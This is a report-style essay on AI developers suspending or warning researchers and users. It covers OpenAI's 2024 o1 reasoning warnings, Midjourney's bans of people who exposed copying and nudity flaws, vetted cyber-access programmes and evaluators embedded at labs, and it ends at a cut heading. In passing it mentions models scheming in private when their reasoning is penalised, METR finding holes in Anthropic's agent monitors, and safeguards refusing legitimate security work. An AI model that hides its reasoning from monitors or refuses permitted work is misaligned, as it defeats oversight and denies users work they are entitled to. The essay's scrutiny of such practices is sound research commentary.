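Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026) attributes the "false positive" explanation to Anthropic, while NDTV attributes the phrase to Molina. If it was a false positive and the email was accurate, human review had confirmed a machine's mistake. The sentence about review may also have been standard wording that Anthropic sends to everybody.

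Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent software OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, had lost his Claude account earlier in the month but got it back within hours. Anthropic's email cited an "internal investigation of suspicious signals", according to *Anthropic Briefly Suspends OpenClaw Founder’s Claude Access, Quickly Reinstates Account*. Shortly before the suspension, Anthropic had stopped covering OpenClaw use in its Claude subscriptions, which Steinberger publicly criticised. Anthropic gave no public reason for the suspension. The timing raises suspicion, but an automated system could have reacted to unusual traffic from his software without anyone considering who he was.

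Belo's case matters more to universities and laboratories, because Anthropic suspended everyone there at once. According to Anthropic's help page, a user's own account may be in good standing while an organisation they belong to is "on hold" because of unusual activity, and the user can then request a review. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and their connections to other software for most of a day. If a university department shared an account, one student's jailbreak tests could cut off colleagues who had never sent a suspicious prompt. Those colleagues might then object to the tests, even if Anthropic did not.

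Both cases also ended soon after the complaint became public. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer publicly replied to Steinberger's post and offered to help before the company restored the account. Molina wrote afterwards that "Twitter is a service", but Bruno Ferreira writes in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) that there is no telling whether Anthropic acted on its own initiative or because of the bad press. He adds that many other users claimed they had been submitting the form for months without success. Those claims are unverified, and people whose appeals succeed quietly have less reason to post about them.

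Still, publicity probably makes some difference, but a safety researcher is often badly placed to use it. A company can truthfully say that it did nothing wrong, whereas a researcher who complains publicly about losing her account for jailbreaking may have to admit that she broke the terms. If the flaw hasn't been fixed, explaining what she was doing could also help others exploit it.

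## The 2024 warnings over o1's hidden reasoning

Some people have complained in public anyway. In September 2024, several users posted warnings that OpenAI had sent them after they jailbroke its new o1 models or mentioned the models' reasoning.

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Users had known for a couple of years that models often do better on hard problems when told to think step by step. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 to do this by default. Through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to good results, o1 learned to write out a "chain of thought" in which it breaks a problem into steps, corrects its mistakes and tries another approach when one fails. On a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems at the first attempt, and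 the older GPT-4o solved 9.3%.

ChatGPT users saw only a summary of o1's reasoning, written by a second model. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, calls this summary "heavily watered-down". Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, pointed out that API customers paid for the reasoning as output but never received it. OpenAI published a few complete examples with its announcement. In one, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, o1 reasoned for about 800 words before producing a short program.

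### The emails

The warning email accused users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards", Landymore reports. PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes the rest, which told users to stop and follow OpenAI's terms, and said they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning" for further violations. Lodhi's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* says this was OpenAI's internal name for o1. Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) mentioned a ban from ChatGPT, but the quoted email threatened only the loss of the new model, which would have been almost as bad for someone studying o1.

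Lodhi names five people who said OpenAI had warned or flagged them.

| Person | What they say set it off | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Marco Figueroa, Mozilla | A series of jailbreaks for red teaming | Email |
| "thebes", a user of X | The words "reasoning trace" | Email |
| Riley Goodside, Scale AI | Telling the model not to reveal anything about its "reasoning trace" | Warning in the chat |
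| Lukas Bogacz | The words "reasoning trace" | A flag on the account |
| Dyusha Gritsevskiy | The words "internal reasoning" | Email |

Goodside's case is the most revealing, because he had asked the model not to reveal its reasoning. PC Gamer considers it fairly concrete evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context. It suggests that the filter responded to his wording regardless of his purpose, although his earlier messages may also have contributed. Other users reported that the word "reasoning" alone was enough to trigger a warning. If that had always been true, far more people would presumably have complained, since OpenAI was advertising o1 as a reasoning model.

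Someone could have settled the question by sending matched prompts, with and without the phrase, from new accounts. None of these articles describes such a test, and anyone who ran one would have risked further warnings. The filter does seem to have misfired in other ways. In *New reasoning models*, the launch thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports being flagged under the usage policy for asking a question about music theory.

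The press coverage adds little independent confirmation. Landymore, PC Gamer and Lodhi all credit Ars Technica, and the underlying evidence is what users posted. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Business Insider's request for comment. So it isn't known how many warnings OpenAI sent, or whether it meant to warn people who merely mentioned a reasoning trace.

Figueroa's complaint was different from Goodside's. He ran Mozilla's generative-AI bug bounty programmes, which offer up to $15,000 for serious flaws in models, including OpenAI's and Google's. He wrote that he had been too absorbed in red teaming to notice the email, which had put him "on the get banned list", and protested, "we are researching for good!" Since he said the email came after "all my jailbreaks", its accusation of circumventing safeguards was probably accurate. OpenAI may have been reacting to ordinary jailbreaks unrelated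 to hidden reasoning. Mozilla's bounty could not protect him because only OpenAI can waive its terms.

Still, jailbreaks like his were a way to check the claim in OpenAI's recent announcement that o1-preview responded safely to 96% of a set of human-written jailbreaks, up from 77% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *o1 system card* lists external red teaming among the company's safety work before release, so OpenAI accepted that outsiders were useful for this, at least when it had chosen them.

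### Did anyone lose access?

Some o1 users later reported losing access, though it is unclear whether asking about its reasoning was the cause. In *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, a forum thread apparently from around December 2024, one user says OpenAI disabled their API service after o1-mini rejected several prompts. Another member blamed the words "supply your reasoning" in one prompt, which came from OpenAI's own documentation, and said OpenAI had set up the error to protect its trade secret.

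The prompt's wording is a doubtful explanation for the error. The forum member who blamed the wording ran the same prompt through o1-mini in ChatGPT and got a normal answer. The first user got the error even for "hello", while a newly registered account worked, which suggests a problem with the original account. Another customer guessed that OpenAI's monitoring had reacted to something in the model's hidden reasoning, such as a concern about copyright. If so, the customer could not have seen or prevented the text that triggered the error.

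Later in the thread, one customer reported getting an account back after several weeks, and another was still waiting for an answer after nearly four days. These reports are unverified, and the people who wrote them may not have known why OpenAI acted. They make it plausible that some people lost access because of the o1 filters, but they don't identify anyone who lost an account for trying to read the reasoning.

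### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI said in the launch announcement that it hid the reasoning after weighing "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring", and it acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. These reasons for hiding the text do not necessarily justify warning people who ask about it.

The monitoring argument is that a model's reasoning may accurately record how it reached its answer, in which case OpenAI could read it for signs that the model was manipulating a user. But this only works if OpenAI doesn't train the reasoning to look acceptable. The reasoning may then contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to see, so OpenAI hides it.

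Later research supports the step about training. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports that an OpenAI study warned against forcibly correcting bad reasoning and said that monitoring reasoning might be one of the few tools for controlling future AI systems smarter than people.

OpenAI's announcement is hard to reconcile with the principle. In the safety section, OpenAI says that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach o1 human values, but in the passage on hiding the chain of thought, it says it can't train policy compliance onto it. OpenAI may have meant that it taught o1 to reason about the company's rules without penalising anything o1 wrote, but the announcement doesn't explain the difference.

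Even if OpenAI kept to the principle, the argument is mainly a reason not to show raw reasoning to the general public. OpenAI would not need to clean up the text for a researcher who wants it because it is unfiltered. The argument is also a weak reason for warnings, since OpenAI can monitor the reasoning whether or not somebody asks to see it, and the model can decline to reveal it. A warning makes more sense for someone who keeps trying after the model refuses, because one of those attempts may succeed.

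User experience is a reason to hide a model's reasoning by default, but it can't justify warning users who ask to see it. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, observes that open-weight models reveal their reasoning and that it can be long and confusing, which he thinks is probably a good reason to separate it from what users normally see. A button that opens the full text would keep it separate, and anyone who asks for the reasoning has already decided to put up with the clutter.

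Competitive advantage explains more of what OpenAI did. Willison took the phrase to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train models on reasoning it had invested in. Rivals can open accounts too, so OpenAI can't show the text to every customer without also showing it to them. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to hide the text from everyone and to penalize people who extract it in bulk, as it believes the operators of more than 4,000 accounts tried to do in July 2026. It doesn't justify warning someone over two words in a single prompt, because a rival could learn almost nothing from that. It also doesn't rule out showing the text to a few researchers who have signed an agreement not to train on it.

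Willison published his objection on launch day, before the warnings, so he was protesting only the hidden reasoning. He builds software on language models, and he wrote that hiding key details of how a model handled his prompt felt like "a big step backwards". Programmers like him need those details to work out why a prompt failed. Landymore extends the complaint to red teamers, arguing that hiding the reasoning concentrates responsibility for aligning the model at OpenAI.

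### What the reasoning can show

Safety researchers want the reasoning text because a final answer can leave unclear why the model gave it. If the model in the wealth management scenario from Anthropic's Petri tool told a client that a high-risk fund suited her, a researcher couldn't tell from the answer alone whether it had misjudged her finances or knew the fund was wrong for her and recommended it anyway. The reasoning might make this explicit, which matters because a developer would need to fix a mistake and a deception in different ways.

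Outsiders also need the full reasoning text to check what developers claim about their own monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists the monitoring of reasoning among the company's layers of defence. To find out how well it works, a researcher could collect cases in which a model misbehaved, read the reasoning in each, and count how often the reasoning revealed the misbehaviour and how often the monitor flagged it. She can't do this from summaries, because a summary could look harmless either because the reasoning was harmless or because the model that wrote the summary left out the sentence that revealed the misbehaviour.

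The reasoning text is limited as evidence. OpenAI's own argument depends on the reasoning being "faithful and legible", but a model may reach an answer for reasons it never writes down, so reasoning that looks innocent doesn't prove the motive was. Outsiders could also test for this, for instance by changing one fact in a prompt and, if the answer changes, checking whether the reasoning mentions that fact. They can already do this with open-weight models.

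A contracted evaluator may be able to investigate further. CyberScoop reported that the UK AI Security Institute had access to OpenAI's internal monitoring models, which suggests that the institute could test at least part of the system directly.

### Access in 2026

Ronacher wrote in August 2026 that reasoning was still "usually hidden" from users, with open-weight models a welcome exception. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed models, like o1, but "usually" implies that companies may differ in how much reasoning they show and to whom.

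Reasoning summaries have become easier to get through the API, but requests don't always return one. In 2025 Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, listed even the summaries for o3 and o4-mini as limited access. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff says that o3 sometimes leaves the summary out, particularly when the request gives the model tools, and that OpenAI had improved the summaries for GPT-5. Microsoft's more recent documentation still doesn't guarantee a summary for every request. Tests for deception often give the model tools, so summaries from a model like o3 could be missing from the conversations a researcher most wants to understand.

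The same documentation warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning any other way may violate Microsoft's acceptable use policy and lead to throttling (a cap on how fast the customer can send requests) or suspension. Microsoft appears to have enforced this against a customer who wasn't trying to extract anything. Powell (2025) wrote in *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503* on 26 September that Microsoft had throttled his company's access. The notice gave the company 24 hours to fix the problem and described two kinds of violation, one involving biosecurity and the other "chain-of-thought distillation". Powell said the company hadn't changed its prompts recently and asked which prompts had broken the rules.

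A moderator replied on 8 October that Microsoft would restore the service the next day, almost two weeks after Powell's post. He passed on advice to remove phrases such as "think step by step" and "explain your reasoning" from the company's prompts. People had been using the first phrase to improve models' answers since 2022. The exchange survives in a third party's copy of a Microsoft support page, which is weaker evidence than the original. If the copy is accurate, it is better evidence than the 2024 screenshots that ordinary wording can set off this kind of enforcement, because the advice came from Microsoft, which had restricted the account. It also makes the earlier stories about "reasoning trace" more believable, although Azure's filter in 2025 may have worked differently from ChatGPT's in 2024.

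Customers who deal directly with Anthropic or OpenAI can face similar restrictions, because Anthropic detects requests for reasoning and OpenAI banned extracting it in November. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues* says the company may temporarily limit a user's access to particular models after flagging the account for a possible breach of its terms, which is close to the threat in the 2024 emails.

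## Suspensions of people who exposed or probed flaws

In December 2023 Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, banned Reid Southen, an artist who had just shown that its newest model copied scenes from films. Southen has described the bans under his own name and published many of his prompts, so outsiders can check more of his story than of most others.

Southen draws concept art for Hollywood studios and worked on *The Matrix Resurrections*. While trying an early version of Midjourney's sixth model, he found that a short prompt about a film could produce an image almost identical to a shot from that film. He continued the tests with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry.

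### What Southen and Marcus found

In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen describe testing Midjourney with less and less specific prompts. They began with prompts that named a film, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*. Someone who names a film might want a copy, so they next left out the names of films and characters, and Midjourney still drew Darth Vader and the Mandalorian. Finally, they got whole film frames using only the word "screencap" and routine settings.

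In two weeks they collected hundreds of examples of recognisable characters. They compare the near copies to existence proofs in mathematics, which show that something can happen but not how often. Other people got similar results within two days of the first report, and Marcus later wrote that a journalist at Tom's Hardware had broadly reproduced them. Ordinary users could therefore publish an infringing picture without knowing it. The results also suggested that Midjourney had trained on copyrighted films, which the company had not disclosed.

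Copyright is some distance from deception or weapons, but the method was ordinary red teaming.

### The bans and the new terms

Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney first banned him within eight hours of his investigation and posts. Marcus wrote the next day that the company had also wiped Southen's history. Southen opened new accounts to finish the project and lost those too. He says he was banned three times and lost nearly $300 because Midjourney didn't refund his subscriptions. (His article with Marcus could be read as describing four bans, but its summary also gives three.) Midjourney also made it harder to start again by blocking credit cards and email addresses, according to Longpre and colleagues.

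Soon after the first ban, Midjourney changed its terms of service without telling users, as Southen recalls. Marcus and Southen quote a new rule against using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", which could lead to a permanent ban or legal action. The Decoder's *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023) quotes as new another passage, which warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost Midjourney money, the company would "come find You and collect that money from You".

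Neither passage mentions research. Longpre and colleagues describe the change as adding penalties for this kind of investigation, which is one possible reading. A tester who names a film to see whether the model will copy it is arguably trying to infringe, but one who types only "screencap" is not obviously doing so, at least until she knows what the word produces. If she then posts the image beside the original, she can hardly deny knowing that they match, though she might defend the post as criticism, which American copyright law sometimes protects. The Decoder read the change mainly as an attempt to make users responsible for infringing images. The change could deter testers even if Midjourney wrote it for ordinary customers.

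The new wording can't explain the first ban, which came before it. But Midjourney's terms already mentioned infringement, as Marcus pointed out at the time, so the company may have had another rule to cite.

### Why Midjourney may have acted

Midjourney gave Southen no reason, according to Longpre and colleagues, and The Decoder wrote that it had not responded to the criticism. The company has since answered the copyright complaint in court, though not the complaint about the bans. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, and Pillay (2025), in *David Holz*, reports that its lawyers defend AI training as fair use. The studios made much the same accusation as Southen. Willison reproduced part of their complaint, which sets a Midjourney image beside Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.*

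Marcus and Southen believe the company wanted to suppress their findings. The speed of the first ban fits that explanation, and so does some evidence from other users. The Decoder's writer made images of Gandalf with the same kind of prompt and mentioned no ban, and several people posted similar pictures on X. If the prompts alone had triggered an automatic ban, these people should have been at risk too.

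But Southen probably sent many more prompts than they did. He also tested the model and posted the results on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which of the two Midjourney reacted to. The later bans add little evidence, because the company may have been keeping out someone it had already banned. It's hard to believe that the first ban was unrelated to the tests and the posts. The posts seem the likelier cause, but nobody outside Midjourney can confirm that.

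Developers can also respond to this kind of embarrassment without suspending accounts. Marcus and Southen ran similar tests on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, through Microsoft's Bing, and got similar results, but they describe no suspension there. OpenAI may instead have been blocking prompts one by one. A user on X showed that a prompt that had produced C-3PO was later refused.

### A second ban at Midjourney

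Early in 2024 Midjourney banned Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher in Canada who used the service to illustrate his books. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that he typed "dystopian resort" for a book project and got nude images, which Midjourney prohibits. The Debrief tested the service with his help and also got nude images, from the prompt "beach party". Less than 24 hours later, Boucher found a ban notice that gave no reason.

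Boucher asked Midjourney for a refund and copies of his pictures. He also cited Canadian privacy law to request the company's data on him and its reason for the ban. Midjourney had not replied to him or to The Debrief when The Debrief published its article. The filter still let nude images through after the ban when The Daily Dot, another news site, tried similar prompts that week.

Midjourney could have argued that he broke its rules. It acknowledged in its guidelines that harmless prompts would occasionally produce forbidden images and told users to delete those images, but someone documenting the flaw has to keep them. It also required users to "behave respectfully" or lose access, a rule vague enough to cover public criticism.

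Boucher said he was banned for making the flaw public. But The Debrief reports that the ban began at the time of the tests, so his case is weaker evidence of retaliation for publishing than Southen's.

### What anonymous reports can establish

Longpre and colleagues report that four developers suspended researchers, Midjourney most often. The only case they describe is that of Southen, who is one of the paper's 23 authors.

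Their statement is reasonable evidence that suspensions happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection as well. They made it under their own names, and several of them do the kind of testing that gets accounts suspended, so they were well placed to hear about cases from the people affected. They also had little to gain from inventing incidents at companies whose cooperation they were asking for.

A reader still can't tell what any of the anonymous researchers sent to the model, whether the developer gave a reason, or whether it later restored the account. The developer could have suspended a researcher for sharing her login with a student, for example, and she might not have known that was why. It is also unclear whether Midjourney tops the list because it banned many people or because it banned a few people repeatedly. Southen alone accounts for at least three bans.

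The paper states more broadly that developers have suspended researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal, but it cites only the article by Marcus and Southen for this. Its own comparison of developers gives Midjourney partial credit for having an appeals process, so at least the statement about appeals may not be true in every case.

Researchers who lose their accounts have good reasons to stay anonymous, since they may need the developer's goodwill to get them back. Longpre (2024) said in an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that less well-connected researchers also worried about their chances of being hired by the same companies. He said accounts had been lost "in many companies and cases" but did not identify any.

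An anonymous report could be stronger evidence than these are if a university or a journalist read the suspension notice and a sample of the prompts, then published the month, the developer, the type of test and the outcome. Readers would still have to trust the intermediary, but they could compare cases and notice if several people were describing the same one.

### The log4j closure

More recently, a computer security researcher known as log4j on X says that on 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed their account for "Cyber Abuse". The work involved reverse-engineering the software of household electronics, so it wasn't AI safety research, and most of the details come from log4j's own posts.

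log4j had been annoyed by strangely well-targeted adverts on a $3,000 Samsung television. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), log4j first tried to analyse the television's software but found it encrypted. They then opened the set, connected directly to the circuit board and gained full control of the system. log4j reported finding a voice service that was always on and software that recognised what was on the screen, and claimed that the set sent data to Samsung and about 400 partners. Nobody has independently verified all this, and Samsung had not commented publicly.

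OpenAI closed the account about two days after log4j began posting about the television. The company's email described the violation only as "Cyber Abuse" and included an appeal button. log4j says the closure cost them about $500.

Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports that log4j used OpenAI's tools on the television. log4j denies using them to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and says the work was only reverse engineering (studying finished software to learn how it works) on their own machine. They blamed a primitive classifier. OpenAI's terms forbid reverse engineering OpenAI's services, which is different from examining a television the user owns.

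The television may have had nothing to do with the closure. log4j didn't mention it in their post about the ban, and said elsewhere that they had been working on many different programs. As of 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed which activity it had flagged, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*.

Retaliation for publishing seems unlikely. log4j was criticising Samsung, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to protect the company. log4j had also been buying computers to run AI models at home for about two weeks before the closure, partly because OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards kept interrupting the work. So the trouble with the safeguards apparently began before the posts about the television.

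The closest thing to a response from OpenAI came from one of its engineers, Tarun Gogineni. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he wrote on X that people should not lose accounts merely for reverse-engineering devices. He said that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, doesn't prohibit it, that the blocks were largely accidental and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. He was discussing the restrictions in general, and IBTimes UK doesn't report whether log4j got the account back. The closure was a mistake if Gogineni was right about the policy and log4j described the work accurately.

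Other users told CafeF's reporters or wrote online that they had lost accounts under the same label, though they had done no security work. One said OpenAI rejected an appeal within an hour with a form letter. Another said that after several appeals the account came back in about 20 minutes. These stories are unverified, but they fit Gogineni's admission that the safeguards were catching people by accident.

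log4j bought three more machines after the closure and moved to running models at home. That removes the developer's leverage over the work, but log4j warned that it makes sense only for people with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare.

### Testing or publication

A developer that suspends someone for testing may only be applying a rule that is too broad. Suspending someone for publishing is worse because it punishes criticism, even when the developer tolerated the tests. The o1 warnings don't help distinguish these motives, since none of the five named recipients reported losing an account. Belo and Steinberger did lose access, but they weren't testing Claude for flaws.

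The timing of a suspension rarely shows which of the two motives was behind it. Longpre said in his talk that academics want to post a finding before somebody else does, so testing and publication often happen close together, as they did for Southen.

| Date | Developer | What the person did | Action taken | Reason given | Reversed? | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2023 | Midjourney | Reid Southen showed that the model copied film images and posted the results | Three bans by his count, without refunds | None | No reversal reported | Access was cut: strong. Because of testing: plausible. Because of publication: somewhat likelier, unproven |
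| Early 2024 | Midjourney | Tim Boucher showed that harmless prompts produced nudity | Ban | None | Not when The Debrief published | Access was cut: strong. Because of testing: plausible. Because of publication: possible |
| By March 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney | Unnamed people did public-interest research, as reported by Longpre and colleagues | Suspensions | Withheld | Unknown | Access was cut: moderate. Because of testing or publication: can't be judged |
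| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI | log4j reverse-engineered software, reportedly including a television's (security work) | Account closed | "Cyber Abuse" | Unknown | Access was cut: fairly strong. Because of the security work: likely, unconfirmed. Because of publication: no good evidence |

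## Access by permission and how it is withdrawn

log4j was not alone in finding cybersecurity safeguards obstructive. By August 2026 many people who defend computer networks were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Developers have responded with vetted access. They check who someone is and what work the person plans to do, then offer a model that refuses less often, or one that other customers can't use at all.

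Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme now has two tiers: Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which adds authorised attacks on systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers under rules updated on 6 October 2026: Defense Access, which resembles Daybreak Blue; Red Team Access, for offensive testing; and Specialized Access, for tests of systems like power grids.

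### Getting approved

An individual applying for Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in, before OpenAI checks her identity. She must also disable password sign-in. OpenAI warns that finishing these steps doesn't guarantee approval. It also weighs the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures that ability, and a well-known researcher would presumably find it easier to demonstrate than a beginner.

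Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Its rules for organisations seeking Red Team Access are more specific. A testing firm can apply with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent sample of its work or a client reference. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval either, but a firm can check them before it applies.

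| For individuals | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Anthropic's Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Defensive security work on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test | Defensive security work, including independent bug-bounty research |
| Monitoring | Other safeguards still apply, and approval brings no exemption from data retention | Anthropic requires data retention so it can look for misuse |
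| Time to a decision | No published target | Two days, as a target |
| After a rejection | Another attempt if the system offers one | A new application after seven days |
| Grounds for removal | A lapse in the plan or security setup, or another eligibility or policy decision | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies, in its "sole discretion" |

Anthropic's approval relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards and leaves the usage policy in force. OpenAI's separate biology programme is limited to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which rules out most people working alone.

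Both companies also have programmes for outside researchers. Anthropic's is called the External Researcher Access Program. A researcher who tests models for deception would fit better in such a programme, but she would still need to find out whether admission permits the tests that the usage policy forbids.

### Keeping the approval

OpenAI and Anthropic don't give these approvals a fixed expiry date, but they can end them by changing the requirements. OpenAI told existing individual members to add a security key by 1 October 2026 or lose access. Anthropic's Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived API keys on 15 December.

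A member can also lose Daybreak Blue by switching off the required security setting. Switching it back on doesn't restore her approval, so she has to verify her identity again, and OpenAI may turn her down. At Anthropic, an organisation that exceeds the user limit in one of the higher tiers loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under. Anthropic's rules explain how to reapply after a rejection but not how to contest a withdrawal.

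An approval can also become less useful without being withdrawn. OpenAI reduces refusals for Daybreak Blue members on GPT-5.6 Sol and some of the first GPT-6 models, but gives them the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Less restrictive access to those two models requires Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. A researcher working alone may therefore keep her approval but have no advantage over ordinary customers on the models she most needs to test.

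### The August 2026 lockout

On 19 August 2026, nine days after OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue, approved users began to report that it had disappeared from their accounts. One wrote in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had passed verification on 11 August and had been using the tier since. Another had had access for only one day. OpenAI's website now showed them the option to start verification, as if they had never applied, and several said they had received no notice.

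OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users" and that it had emailed them a way to verify again. This failed for some of them. One user followed the instructions three times, was rejected each time, and then could not start the process at all. OpenAI's support staff confirmed to another user, who had held trusted access for more than a month, that the technical issue was responsible, but later said they could not restore the old approval or change the new rejection.

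OpenAI confirmed the lockout but described the number of affected users only as "limited", and didn't say which countries they were in. About a dozen posts in the thread report the loss, but some may come from the same people and no poster says where they live, so the lockout's size and geography remain unknown.

The cause is also unclear. OpenAI later wrote on its help page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, adding, "This was our error". That wording suggests that the original checks may have approved people they should have rejected, and that OpenAI deliberately withdrew their access after fixing the checks. This would explain why people who had passed once failed the second time. But one user found that OpenAI's system still listed their account as eligible, which looks more like an ordinary bug.

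Under either explanation, these users lost access through OpenAI's mistake and had to reapply and risk rejection, because OpenAI promised only to review them under its current requirements. They kept their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so they lost much less than someone OpenAI bans. Still, anyone halfway through a project had to continue with a model that refused more often. One user said they got an error when they tried to open old conversations in Codex.

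### Testing models before release

Evaluators who test unreleased models usually need the developer to invite them or agree to their proposal, rather than applying through a web page. The developer then sets terms for that project. *Frontier AI Auditing* says these terms are set in bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees. It adds that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

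The nonprofit METR has described several such projects. When it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In a project METR published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

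For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read their chains of thought, the kind of text OpenAI had warned o1 users not to seek. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that appeared in the published version. Although this is not the same as approving METR's conclusions, METR would have trouble convincing readers of a conclusion if it had to leave out the evidence.

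In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, covering access to new models before and after release, as SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports. Such memorandums usually record the parties' intentions and give neither side much to enforce in court. The UK AI Security Institute has had unusually deep access to OpenAI's safeguards, but that doesn't show that OpenAI must grant it again for the next model.

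The contracts are rarely public, so outsiders can't check whether any developer has promised to invite the same evaluator back. METR's experience is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic gave it much deeper access in the autumn after it found holes in the company's monitoring in the spring. But Anthropic had let METR in to look for those holes. A better test of the relationship would be how Anthropic responds to a finding it had not asked for and did not want published.

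### Evaluators inside the company

The deeper access came from a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

Anthropic has carried out its pledge with one evaluator so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question the redactions.

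Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons section of Anthropic's risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had objected in an open letter to this kind of commercial tie.

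On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. That seems right if OpenAI decides separately for each evaluation what the evaluators need to see, since an employee can come across a problem that nobody planned to investigate.

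Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. Apollo will then publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

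The terms reported by Reuters and Mowshowitz cover what evaluators may see and publish in much more detail than who may end the arrangement. They include no promise to let an evaluator finish an investigation and no duty to renew Apollo's access after four months. The publication rights may still offer some protection. If Anthropic removed METR's staff just as they found something alarming, METR could probably say publicly that its access had ended, and readers would draw their own conclusions about why.

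An evaluator can also keep its access but learn less from it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, Apollo's staff could spend four months in OpenAI's offices and hear very little from the people who know where the problems are.

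### The June 2026 government order

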